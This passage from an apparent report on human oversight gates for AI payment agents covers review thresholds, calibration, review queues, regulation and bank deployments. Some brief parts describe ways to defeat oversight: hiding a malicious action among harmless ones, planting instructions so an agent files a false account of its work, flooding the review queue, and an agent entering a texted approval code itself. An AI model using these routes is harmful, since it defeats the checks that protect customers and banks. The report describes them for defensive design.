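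The main remedy is a cumulative limit, which applies to the total paid over a period rather than to each payment. The forged cheques in Illinois averaged about $600. If the bank had also reviewed any payee who received more than $5,000 from one account within six months, a review would have been triggered at around the ninth cheque of that size, with 33 still to come.

A cumulative limit needs more careful design than a single-payment limit:

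- Aldermoor should keep one total per payee and another per customer. The payee total would catch a bookkeeper who pays only herself, but it would miss a fraud that spreads the money over twenty new accounts. The customer total would catch that.

- The period should roll forward, for example over the last seven days. If the total resets every Monday, a payer can use the full allowance on Sunday and again the next morning.

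- The total must include payments that are still in progress. If two payments of £6,000 reach the policy check at the same moment and each sees a total of zero, both pass a £10,000 limit. The check therefore has to reserve the amount before it releases the payment.

- A separate total for the agent, across all customers, would help with the 3,000 overpaid invoices, because no customer's own total might look unusual.

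### Triggers other than the amount

Lenders have long combined loan size with other signs of risk. *The Effect of Delegation of Decision Rights and Control*, a study of small-business lending, describes a bank that lets loan officers decide some loans themselves but sends larger and riskier ones to more senior staff. Over several years, a loan officer learns things about a borrower that are hard to write down, and the study's results suggest that some of this knowledge is lost when the case goes to senior staff. A payments reviewer also lacks this kind of knowledge when she opens a case from a customer she has never dealt with.

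Payments companies describe a similar mix for automated systems. PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval* includes payment size, unfamiliar activity and conflicting information among the factors that bring in a person. A trigger for conflicting information would suit the Westbrook Timber payment particularly well. If a separate program compared the invoice total with the payment request, it would find £1,850 against £18,500 and could show the reviewer where to look.

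Each trigger changes one of the terms in the formula, so a bank can set different limits for different kinds of payment. The illustrative figures below keep the £6 review cost and the 80 percent catch rate fixed, and change one other thing at a time.

| Payment | What changes | Break-even threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supplier payment | Nothing (p = 0.2%, s = 60%) | £6,250 |
| First payment to a new payee | p rises to 1% | £1,250 |
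| Behaviour unusual for this customer or agent | p rises to 2% | £625 |
| Transfer between the customer's own accounts | s falls to 5% | £75,000 |
| Payment that is very hard to recall | s rises to 95% | About £3,950 |
| Vulnerable customer | Each pound lost counts as three | About £2,080 |

Aldermoor reviews every first payment to a new payee, which is stricter than the £1,250 threshold in the table. This can be justified because later payments to the same payee will go through more easily, so the first review also helps protect those.

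The row for vulnerable customers involves a moral judgement. The formula treats every lost pound alike, but losing £400 may be a nuisance to one customer and leave another unable to pay the rent. The bank has to choose how heavily to weight vulnerable customers' losses, and three is only an example.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an agent's error can change an outside system in a way that restoring a saved copy of the agent cannot reverse. They had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, none of them in banking. Restoring the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have repeated. When a bank estimates s, it should therefore count only money that it can get back from the payee or the payee's bank.

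Each added trigger also lengthens the review queue. If four triggers each independently flag 5 percent of payments, together they stop more than 18 percent.

### Confidence thresholds

All the triggers so far rely on facts about the payment or the customer. A bank can also have the agent rate its confidence that its work is correct, and send the cases with the lowest ratings to a person.

The optimal form of this rule goes back to C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition, as Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, note. Chow's rule accepts the machine's answer only if the probability that it is right is high enough to make an expert's time a waste. For a payment, let q be the probability that this particular payment is correct. Its chance of being wrong is then 1 − q, and putting that in place of p in the break-even formula gives the rule: skip the review if

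q ≥ 1 − c / (d × s × A)

The confidence q required to skip review rises with the amount. If a review costs £6 and catches 80 percent of wrong payments, and 60 percent of the money sent in error can't be recovered, a £400 payment can skip review when q is at least 96.9 percent. An £18,500 payment needs 99.93 percent. A payment below £12.50 isn't worth reviewing even if it is certainly wrong.

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, 99 percent of the payments given a 99 percent probability of being correct are correct. Suppose an agent gives 99.95 percent to a group of £18,500 payments, but only 99.5 percent of them are correct. They would all skip review, although each review would have cost £6 and prevented an average loss of £44.40.

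Checking calibration at this level takes a lot of data. Among 10,000 payments, a true accuracy rate of 99.93 percent means about seven errors, and 99.8 percent means about 20. An agent that gives its confidence in whole percentages can't express the difference between these rates.

A bank can group past payments by the agent's stated confidence, count the errors in each group and use the observed error rates in place of the stated numbers. This helps only if the agent tends to state lower confidence for its wrong answers than for its right ones.

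Chatrath and colleagues, mainly from the AI company Scale AI, tested this on 16 agent systems in clinical auditing rather than banking. Each system received 750 cases and returned a verdict on each, with its confidence as a percentage. For example, a system had to decide whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan.

Many of the confidence percentages were poorly calibrated. Google's three Gemini models gave 100 percent confidence ratings on up to 73 percent of cases, but none was right more than 79.3 percent of the time in the half of cases where its confidence was highest.

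The systems were also only moderately good at ranking their own answers by how likely they were to be right. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The 16 systems scored between 0.56 and 0.71, and the more accurate systems did not score higher.

To measure how this affected human workload, the researchers set a target of 76 percent correct verdicts for the agent and its reviewers together. They used half of the cases to choose the confidence threshold that needed the least review, with a safety margin of five percentage points. They then tested the same threshold on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower end of its estimated reliability, at 95 percent confidence, reached the target.

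| System | Right without review | AUROC | Sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 33.9% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review to qualify. The published figures imply that Sonnet 5 was right on about 84 percent of the cases that no person reviewed, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.4.

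However, the amount of review at a single target is a noisy measure. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its answers better than MiniMax-M3 but needed far more review, because its only suitable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, and none gave a workable threshold short of reviewing everything. This kind of overshoot doesn't explain the gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, since Sonnet 5 had both less review and a higher estimated reliability (85.6 percent against 82.8 percent).

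A target of 76 percent would be far too low for a bank whose agent already gets 99.8 percent of payments right, but the method of testing still applies. Without the safety margin, only 46 percent of the chosen thresholds passed on new cases, compared with 95 percent with it. A bank that sets a threshold on last year's payments and tests it on the same payments is likely to find that it works less well on new ones.

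The study also assumed that reviewers would correctly resolve 90 percent of the cases they received, but no clinician reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues therefore calculated how far that figure could fall before each system stopped qualifying. It could fall to 67.7 percent for Sonnet 5 and 80.5 percent for GPT-5.4. If reviewers had been right 75 percent of the time, only Sonnet 5 would still have met the target.

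## What happens when reviewers cannot keep up with the queue?

The break-even threshold accounts for only one review at a time, but reviewers divide their hours among all the cases in the queue, so each extra case makes others wait longer. The added wait is slight when the team has time to spare and very large when it is almost fully busy.

### Five reviewers and 54 cases an hour

The arrival rate is the number of cases that join the queue per hour, and the service rate is the number that one reviewer can finish per hour. Utilisation, the share of their time that reviewers spend on cases, is the arrival rate divided by the number of cases the whole team can finish per hour.

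Suppose Aldermoor has five reviewers who each finish one case every five minutes, so together they can finish 60 an hour. If 54 cases arrive per hour, utilisation is 90 percent, but a queue can still form because cases arrive unevenly. Eight may arrive in one five-minute spell and only one in the next, and reviewers can't use idle time in a quiet spell to handle cases that haven't arrived yet.

The Erlang C formula, which the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang devised for telephone exchanges, gives the chance that a new case has to wait. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for controlling agents while they run, applies the same model to cases that agents pass to people. Let a be the arrival rate divided by the service rate, here 54 / 12 = 4.5, and let ρ be utilisation. For five reviewers:

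S = 1 + a + a²/2 + a³/6 + a⁴/24

X = (a⁵/120) / (1 − ρ)

chance of waiting = X / (S + X)

With these figures, S is 47.9 and X is 153.8, so 76 percent of cases have to wait. The mean wait is the probability of waiting, 0.76, divided by the team's spare capacity of 60 − 54 = 6 cases an hour, which gives 0.127 hours, or about 7.6 minutes.

| Cases per hour | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Mean wait | Average number waiting |
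|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 70% | 38% | 1.3 minutes | 0.9 |
| 48 | 80% | 55% | 2.8 minutes | 2.2 |
| 54 | 90% | 76% | 7.6 minutes | 6.9 |
| 57 | 95% | 88% | 17.6 minutes | 16.7 |
| 58.8 | 98% | 95% | 47.5 minutes | 46.6 |

When 58.8 cases arrive an hour, more than a quarter of them wait over an hour, compared with about 1 in 500 when 54 arrive. The formula doesn't apply at 60 or more because the queue never reaches a steady state. If 66 cases arrive every hour, the backlog grows by six an hour, or 48 over an eight-hour day.

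The model assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times follow a specific distribution in which most are short and a few are very long, that all reviewers work equally fast from one shared queue, and that no case leaves before someone reviews it. The 47-minute wait is a long-run average. A team that clears its queue every evening would usually see shorter waits, because a queue this close to capacity takes many days to reach its average length.

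Agents are likely to break the assumption of independent arrivals. If many customers ask their agents to pay the week's invoices at nine on Monday, 60 cases might arrive at once. Five reviewers would need an hour to clear them, and the average case would wait about 27 minutes even if no other cases arrived.

### What a lower threshold does to the wait

Suppose Aldermoor's £10,000 limit produces 54 cases an hour, and a manager wants to lower the limit slightly, which would add 4.8 cases an hour. Reviewers would have 9 percent more work, but the mean wait would become six times as long.

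The lower limit looks easy to justify if staff time is the only cost counted. These reviews take five minutes, half the time assumed in the earlier calculation, so each costs £3. With the same error, catch and recovery rates as before, the break-even threshold is £3,125, well below £10,000.

Counting the waiting time changes the answer. The average number of waiting cases rises from 6.9 to 46.6, so the 4.8 extra cases add almost 40 hours of waiting for every hour of operation, or about eight and a quarter hours per extra case. Most of that delay falls on other customers' payments. If an hour's delay costs £1 per payment, an extra case costs about £11.30, and the break-even threshold rises to about £11,700. On these figures, the manager should leave the limit where it is.

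Two theoretical papers build this effect into the decision to review. In *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), each review has a fixed cost plus a delay cost that rises with the length of the queue, and each additional case raises the delay cost by at least as much as the one before. In *Queue & AI* (2026), the threshold for checking an AI draft depends on how busy the reviewers are, because a longer check pushes the team closer to capacity and delays other tasks. A bank could likewise raise its review threshold at busy times. This would shorten waits, but anyone who noticed the pattern could send a bad payment then, when it is less likely to be reviewed.

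Hiring is often the better remedy. With a sixth reviewer, the mean wait at 58.8 cases an hour falls from 47.5 minutes to 2.5. At £36 an hour, the new reviewer is worth the wage if an hour's delay costs more than about 82p per payment. Each extra case would then add only about 15 minutes of waiting, so Aldermoor could set a much lower limit. The queue would stay short because the six reviewers would be idle 18 percent of the time, though that may look like waste on a staffing report.

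McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) suggests why banks may resist paying for idle reviewers. For an agent doing a customer service task in banking, it puts human oversight at 70 to 75 percent of variable running costs and language model fees at 20 to 25 percent. These shares exclude fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, though people often quote such figures as shares of total cost. McKinsey also expects experts to review 10 to 20 percent of agent runs in customer onboarding. It doesn't explain how it arrived at either estimate, so both are rough judgements rather than measurements.

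Reviewers can also shorten the queue by reading less. If each of the five spends four and a half minutes on a case instead of five, the mean wait at 58.8 cases an hour drops from 47.5 minutes to 5.5. At 54 cases an hour, spending an extra half-minute on each case, perhaps to open the invoice, raises the mean wait from 7.6 minutes to about 105 minutes. A manager who watches only waiting times would therefore rate skimming above careful work.

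### Which case comes first, and who gets it

If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, a £200,000 payment to a new payee gets the same priority as a £10,500 payment to the electricity company. Aldermoor could instead rank cases by the loss each review is likely to prevent per minute of work. This would favour large payments, risky payees and quick checks.

Putting urgent cases first shortens their wait but lengthens the wait for other cases, so the average wait stays the same. At 58.8 cases an hour, if one case in five is urgent and goes to the front, urgent cases wait just over a minute on average, while the rest wait 59 minutes instead of 47.5. If staff mark half of all cases urgent, the label becomes much less useful.

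Deadlines complicate ranking by risk. A moderately risky payment due at five o'clock today may need attention before a riskier one due on Thursday. One workable rule is to sort cases into a few risk bands, put the nearest deadline first within each band, and move a case up a band as its deadline approaches. Without the last step, low-risk cases can wait until they are overdue because riskier ones keep arriving.

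Sharing one queue greatly reduces waiting. If Aldermoor divided the 54 hourly arrivals at random among five personal queues, the mean wait would rise from 7.6 minutes to 45, since one reviewer could be idle while another had ten cases. The software should assign the next case to whoever becomes free. If reviewers choose for themselves, they may take the easy cases and leave the hard ones waiting.

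Some restrictions on who can review a case are necessary, even though they leave fewer reviewers available. Under maker-checker, the employee who instructed the agent should not approve its payment, nor should whoever wrote the rules the agent was following. When an agent proposes a refused payment again, the case should go back to the person who refused it, or to a senior colleague who can see the earlier refusal. If only two people may approve payments above £100,000, the bank has to calculate the waiting time for those payments separately.

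In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) advise organisations to set a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each level of risk. They suggest tracking measures such as the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each case and how often reviewers override the agent. When the load exceeds the limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

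*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that review AI output, sets a hard cap on review time per period, for example 100 hours a week. Unfinished work carries over:

next backlog = the larger of 0 and (backlog + new work − cap)

Five Aldermoor reviewers working eight hours each have a combined cap of 40 hours a day. If 44 hours of work arrive daily, the backlog after ten working days is 40 hours, a full day's work for the whole team. The cap ensures that nobody has to rush, but it doesn't shorten the wait for customers at the back of the queue. The bank still has to reduce the incoming work or hire another reviewer. Pausing agents is the quickest way to reduce the work, but invoices still fall due while the agents are paused.

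### When nobody answers in time

An ageing alarm warns the team that a case is running out of time. It should track the oldest unresolved case, because the average wait of completed cases leaves out those still waiting. It also has to sound early enough for reviewers to reach the case. If a payment is due at 5:00 and the cases ahead of it take 40 minutes to clear, the alarm has to sound before 4:20.

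If no one responds to the alarm, the bank needs a rule for what happens at the deadline. It can refuse the payment, pass the case to someone else or let the payment go through.

When no reviewer answers in time, refusing is the safest choice for payments, and it is the default that IMDA recommends. Besanson's design also denies an action if no reviewer answers while it is still possible to stop or reverse it. This default also blocks customers' correct payments, so the bank should tell the furniture maker at once so that it can pay the merchant another way.

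Passing the case to a senior colleague works when the first reviewer is ill or at lunch, but works badly when the whole team is overloaded, because there are fewer senior staff and the cases reach them together. The system should transfer the case well before the final deadline, and refuse it if the second person does not answer either.

Releasing payments that reviewers have not reached turns the gate off when the bank is busiest. If 66 cases arrive per hour and the team can read 60, at least six an hour must eventually leave the queue unread, and under this rule the bank pays them all. A fraudster who learned of the rule could flood the queue with harmless cases so that a fraudulent payment goes through unread. The rule suits only actions that are easy to undo, which rarely need a gate.

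### Legal limits on waiting

The law can set a much tighter deadline than the invoice does. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires the payee's bank to make an instant euro payment available within ten seconds after the payer's bank receives the order. If the payer's bank has no confirmation by then, it must immediately restore the payer's account. Banks in the euro area have had to offer these payments around the clock since October 2025.

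No reviewer can open a case and read an invoice in ten seconds. The regulation describes this problem in sanctions checks, where banks compared the payer and payee of every instant payment with lists of people whose assets are frozen. The checks flagged very many payments, most of them wrongly, and banks rejected the flagged payments because staff could not review them in time. The regulation therefore replaces this screening with a check of each bank's own customers against the same lists at least once a day.

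Other checks have to run in software too. The payer's bank confirms that the account holds enough money, and a name check compares the payee's name with the account number before the customer authorises the payment. Customers can set a maximum for instant payments, per day or per transaction, and the bank must not execute an order that exceeds it. A business that uses an agent could set a low maximum and send larger sums by ordinary transfer, which leaves time for a person to review them.

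If a bank wants a person to review an agent's instant payments, the review has to come before the payment order. An agent can prepare the payment, wait an hour for approval and then submit the order, and the ten-second limit starts only at submission. This is clearest when the agent belongs to the customer. When it belongs to the bank, a regulator might say that the customer's request has already reached the bank, so the contract should state when a request becomes a payment order.

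In the UK, HM Treasury's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* let a bank delay a payment for much longer, but only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer led to the order. The power covers sterling payments within the UK that the payer has authorised, and excludes those that the payee initiates, such as many card payments.

For an order that Aldermoor receives on a Monday, with no bank holidays that week, the timetable is:

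- By the end of Tuesday, the bank must have established its grounds for suspicion. It must also have told the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and any information it needs, unless telling the customer would be unlawful.

- By the end of Friday, the fourth business day after Monday, it must have paid or refused.

Time in the review queue counts against both limits. If nobody opens the case until Wednesday and the bank has no other grounds for suspicion, it has already lost the power to delay the payment. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) says that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious, and that a bank must pay as soon as its enquiries show that it should, without waiting for the fourth day.

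The power to delay payments would not help with the £18,500 payment to Westbrook Timber, because the agent misplaced a decimal point by mistake and no fraud was involved. A shortage of reviewers is not a ground for delay either. Aldermoor has to catch such errors before the order exists or within the ordinary time limits.

The bank is also liable for charges and interest that the customer incurs because of the hold, even if it eventually refuses the payment. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, this covers a third party's late-payment charge but not wider losses, such as a missed investment. Larger businesses can agree with their bank to opt out of these delay rules, so Aldermoor needs to know which customers have done so before it relies on the four days.

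### Can more review make outcomes less safe?

A long queue delays tasks, and it may also lower the catch rate if reviewers become less careful as cases accumulate. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) explores what would follow for an agent that writes and runs software, and concludes that sending more actions to a person can let more dangerous ones through.

Turan, an independent researcher, collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deleting files or installing a package, and chose many of them because they were hard to judge. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules gave the clear cases a risk score from 0 to 100, and a language model scored the rest. Actions that scored at or above a threshold went to a reviewer, and the others ran automatically.

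Turan modelled the reviewer as a formula that catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, down to a floor of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 70 percent at the 40th review and 20 percent from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because they were never reviewed or because the simulated reviewer approved them.

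| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, reviewing everything is worse than reviewing about two-thirds, but this result depends on the assumption of reviewer fatigue. When Turan left fatigue out and counted one unreviewed catastrophe as 50 times worse than a false alarm, the best policy was to review almost everything.

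He also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system sent 88 percent of routine actions to review, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40 percent chance of success. When it sent 26 percent, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions, but with 250 it succeeded about as often as under the stricter policy.

None of the results on fatigue came from human reviewers. Even the finding that reviewers only moderately agree on which actions are risky came from three language-model personas, which Turan had label the same actions. He acknowledges this and describes the harm from extra review as a consequence of the assumed formula, which still has to be tested in a human study.

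The formula also assumes a single reviewer who takes no breaks. If all 125 actions went to review but were split among three reviewers, each with a capacity of 50, each would see about 42, and by the same formula they would catch everything. The simulation therefore supports limiting each reviewer's load at least as much as it supports reviewing fewer actions.

Turan excludes bank fraud from his argument because the truth eventually emerges, so a bank can measure whether the person or the software predicts it better. This is only partly convincing for payments, because a reviewer can check an invoice to see whether £18,500 was the right amount, but a tired reviewer may not open it.

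### U.S. Bank and the capped alerts

A bank could use the risk of fatigue as an excuse to limit cases to the number its existing staff can review. U.S. Bank did something similar with its money-laundering checks, although its reason was to save on staff. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network describes the case in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). The case involved conventional monitoring software that examined transactions after they were made, rather than AI agents or a gate before payment.

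The software checked the bank's transactions against a set of rules and sent alerts to investigators, who decided whether to file a suspicious activity report with the authorities. From at least 2009 until July 2014, the bank set the software to produce a certain number of alerts each month and capped the alerts from the six rules that generated the most. It had about 30 investigators in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. An employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts investigators worked on was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels".

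To find out what it was missing, the bank had investigators review a sample of alerts just below the cut-off, which it would normally have ignored. In November 2011, staff concluded that an average of half the transactions in these tests over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. A bank that set its cut-off by risk would have lowered it. Some employees wanted to do so, but the bank stopped the tests in April 2012.

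Ordinary queue statistics would not have revealed the problem, because the suppressed alerts never joined the queue and so were not counted in waiting times or utilisation. The caps were one of several filters. Another rule blocked new alerts on any account that had produced one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. In a June 2013 review of wire transfers, more than 57,000 customers had triggered alerts, but the bank had examined fewer than 100 for suspicious activity.

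When the bank later reviewed parts of the period, it filed 2,121 late reports covering more than $700 million. Reviews of suppressed alerts produced 1,528 of these reports, covering more than $310 million. The reviews covered only six-month periods, so the full number of missed reports was probably much higher.

FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million and said it had already warned the industry that capping alerts based on staffing levels was reckless. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main federal supervisor, fined it another $75 million, and U.S. Bancorp agreed to forfeit $528 million in a settlement with federal prosecutors. Part of the forfeiture counted towards FinCEN's penalty, so the three sums overlap. FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations.

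## How are banks putting these gates into use?

Investigators could reconstruct U.S. Bank's alert caps because they had the bank's internal notes. For AI agents, outsiders mostly have press releases and speeches. These often name the team that approves an agent's work, but rarely give the threshold for sending a case to that team or the share of cases the team refuses.

### Singapore's checkpoint

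On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a white paper called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Eight companies helped develop it, including HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, OCBC, Mastercard and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. SAFR describes a checkpoint between an agent's proposal and the system that would carry it out, the same position as Aldermoor's policy check.

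The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation and does not anticipate what future guidance will contain. MAS doesn't run the checkpoint as a service, so each bank has to build or buy its own.

Before each action, the agent submits a structured record called a governance envelope, which states what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Four components then deal with the proposal, as described in Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026):

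- Agent identity checks that the request comes from an agent in the bank's register. Nothing else happens until this check succeeds.

- The controls repository is the bank's rulebook. It holds internal policies, legal requirements, product rules and any limits that the customer has set.

- The disposition engine compares the proposal with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes.

- The audit log records every decision in a form that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

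Applied to Aldermoor's rules, the four outcomes might look like this:

| Outcome | What happens | Example at Aldermoor |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | The action does not go ahead | A payment from an account the agent has no authority to use |
| Escalate | The action waits for a person | £18,500 to Westbrook Timber, a new payee |
| Observe | The action goes ahead with a flag for monitoring | £9,400 to a regular supplier, twice the usual amount |
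| Auto-execute | The action goes ahead | A £240 phone bill |

Only "escalate" is a human oversight gate. With "observe", a person reviews the action after it happens, so a bank that reports how many actions it "flagged for human attention" should give separate figures for the two.

*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors that guide the choice of outcome: whether the bank can reverse the action, how much money it involves, how badly it could hurt the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. Most of these correspond to terms in the break-even formula. The list omits the reviewers' catch rate and the length of the queue, so a bank that relied on it alone could send its reviewers more cases than they can read.

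The white paper criticizes how firms escalate cases today. Boksic quotes its description of a typical escalation as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. SAFR's log would record how long each stage took, so a bank could look for approvals that took four seconds.

One weakness is that the envelope comes from the agent. The white paper acknowledges that an attacker who plants instructions in the agent's input could make it submit a false but consistent account of its work. Boksic recommends comparing the envelope with an independent record of the agent's calls. He writes for Treblle, which sells such records, but the advice is sound because a false envelope would conflict with a record the agent did not write.

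Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install the checkpoint. With native integration, developers change the agent to produce the governance record before each action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts an existing agent's calls to other systems. A gateway suits a bank that bought its agent from a vendor and can't change the code, but an intercepted call may contain only a payee and an amount, without the evidence behind the payment. Native integration can supply that evidence, but it still needs the payment system to block any payment that lacks a record, because a fault in the agent could let it pay without producing one.

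### The SAFR pilots

The white paper includes examples from Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC with its private bank, Bank of Singapore. In the payments and treasury examples, agents carry out routine transactions on their own within preset mandates. A person makes the main decision when setting the mandate, and the gate handles exceptions. In the wealth-management examples, agents review documents and write structured assessments for compliance work, so an error would appear in the assessment before it could affect a decision.

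Rajah & Tann Asia and Fintech News Singapore do not give a monetary limit or name an approver for any of these examples, and they do not report how many errors the checkpoint stopped. Another bank could copy the architecture from their descriptions but would have to work out its own thresholds.

Bank of Singapore's agent, SOWA, drafts source-of-wealth reports. A person checks every report, so the gate has no monetary threshold. A relationship manager quoted by the bank used to spend days searching emails and documents before writing a report. She now verifies the details and refines SOWA's draft. Relationship managers know their clients well, which helps them notice a wrong figure, but they also have an interest in winning the client. The separate reviewers who give final approval, mentioned in IMDA's case study, are therefore an important part of this gate.

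MAS has continued the project since July. In October, Tan (2026) reported in *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* that MAS had released an open-source version of SAFR for firms to experiment with.

### Commonwealth Bank's fraud rules

Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CommBank) provides the clearest example of a gate in daily use. Its agent looks for new fraud patterns in payment data, assesses how serious they are and proposes rules to detect them. The bank's fraud analytics team reviews and approves new rules before they take effect, according to CommBank (2026). The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules.

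Approving a fraud rule affects far more people than approving one payment. CommBank processes more than 20 million payments a day, so a rule that applied to all of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand would disrupt more than 20,000 legitimate payments daily. But an analyst can test a proposed rule, unlike a decision on a single invoice, by running it on last month's transactions and counting the frauds it would have caught and the legitimate payments it would have stopped.

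The Financial Stability Board's June draft includes a case study that matches CommBank's agent in almost every detail but does not name the bank. The case study credits the agent with helping to reduce fraud losses by over 20 percent in the first half of the 2026 financial year from the same period a year earlier.

In its April announcement, CommBank makes a more modest claim, crediting its fraud detection technology as a whole with "a role" in the reduction. CommBank (2026) had already reported the same fall in February, before it announced the agent, and attributed it to AI methods in general. CommBank did not say in April when the agent began operating, so the agent may have run for only part of the half-year in question, which ended on 31 December 2025 according to CommBank's *2026 Half Year Results Briefing* (2026). IT Brief Australia reported that CommBank did not disclose whether the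 agent had measurably changed scam losses or false positives.

Even if the agent deserved all the credit, the figure would not measure how well the gate works. Suppose the agent proposes 100 rules, of which 90 are good and ten would block many honest customers. Fraud losses may fall further if the analysts approve all 100 than if they refuse the ten, because a rule that blocks too many payments also blocks some fraud. Refusing the ten would mean fewer honest customers are blocked, which fraud losses don't measure. To measure the gate, CommBank would have to count the rules that analysts refused or changed and estimate what those rules would have done.

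### Other agents inside banks

BNY, an American bank, was using two kinds of agent by June 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*. One looks for security weaknesses in the bank's systems, writes code to fix them and asks a manager for approval. The other validates payment instructions, a role similar to the checker's.

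The Financial Stability Board describes an "AI Approver Assistant" used in lending at an unnamed regional bank. The tool, which is generative AI rather than a full agent, extracts data from a small business's documents and drafts the credit proposal, which used to take more than a day and now takes 15 minutes. Credit approvers rated over 70 percent of its content as valuable reference material.

The tool's data extraction is more than 80 percent accurate, which leaves a lot for people to check. If accuracy were exactly 80 percent and errors were independent, a proposal with ten extracted figures would have all of them right only about one time in nine. The tool matched manual reviewers at finding inconsistent data in every test case, though the Financial Stability Board does not give the number of cases. Faster drafting also moves the bottleneck to the approvers, who need time to go back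 to the documents.

OCBC introduced its HELIOS platform in July 2026 to check prospective private-banking clients, and the main result it reports is speed. According to OCBC (2026), clients can open an account in 15 business days, compared with an industry median of about six weeks. The bank says it has kept its compliance standards, but the shorter wait is not evidence of this, since less checking by staff would also shorten it.

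Other systems are at an earlier stage. Fiserv, which supplies software to banks, launched agentOS in May 2026 with built-in human approval steps and emergency stops. PYMNTS reported in August that two institutions were running a test version.

JPMorgan Chase is still building its controls for more advanced agents. Its *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 letter to the Financial Stability Board, suggests that firms sort risky actions into those they prohibit, those that need human approval or dual authorisation, and those that need other controls. It also recommends checking patterns in approvals, changes and overrides for signs that reviewers are rubber-stamping, and warns that human review may have practical limits when several agents work together. The letter gives no thresholds or results from the bank's own agents.

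### Agents that belong to customers

All these banks can put a checkpoint in front of their own agents, which they control, but a customer's agent comes from outside the bank. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can carry out tasks such as bookings and purchases. Some bank customers have given agents their usernames and passwords. An agent that logs in this way has the same permissions as the customer, and the bank's systems can't reliably distinguish between the two, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026).

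Several American firms responded in October. The table also draws on The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) and PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*.

| Firm | Measure | What an outside agent may still do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October: no outside agents in customer accounts | Read data through open-banking providers such as Plaid |
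| Bank of America | 14 October: limits on access to consumer deposits until it settles who is liable | Read balances through authorised connectors |
| Citigroup | 16 October: no logins or transactions by outside agents | Read limited data through certain providers |
| Charles Schwab | 16 October: blocks unauthorised agents that try to move money | Read data through controlled connections, once Schwab has finished developing them |
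| Wells Fargo | Terms from 24 November: agents at the customer's own risk | Use the account, unless the bank withdraws access |

Wells Fargo's terms treat every transaction that an agent starts as authorised by the customer, and they disclaim any duty to monitor agents. JPMorgan's terms from 1 January 2027 include a similar clause, under which a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does, although the bank also forbids outside agents to log in. These terms determine who pays for a mistake, but they do not require anyone to review a payment before it goes through.

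Of the five banks, only Bank of America has stated a position that amounts to a gate. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC on 14 October that the bank was working with AI providers to ensure that a human authorises money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. The bank is still developing the protocols. One difficulty will be making sure the approval comes from the customer. If the bank texts a code to a phone whose messages the agent can read, the agent can enter the code itself. The request has to reach the customer by a route that the agent can't use, such as a fingerprint check in the bank's own app.

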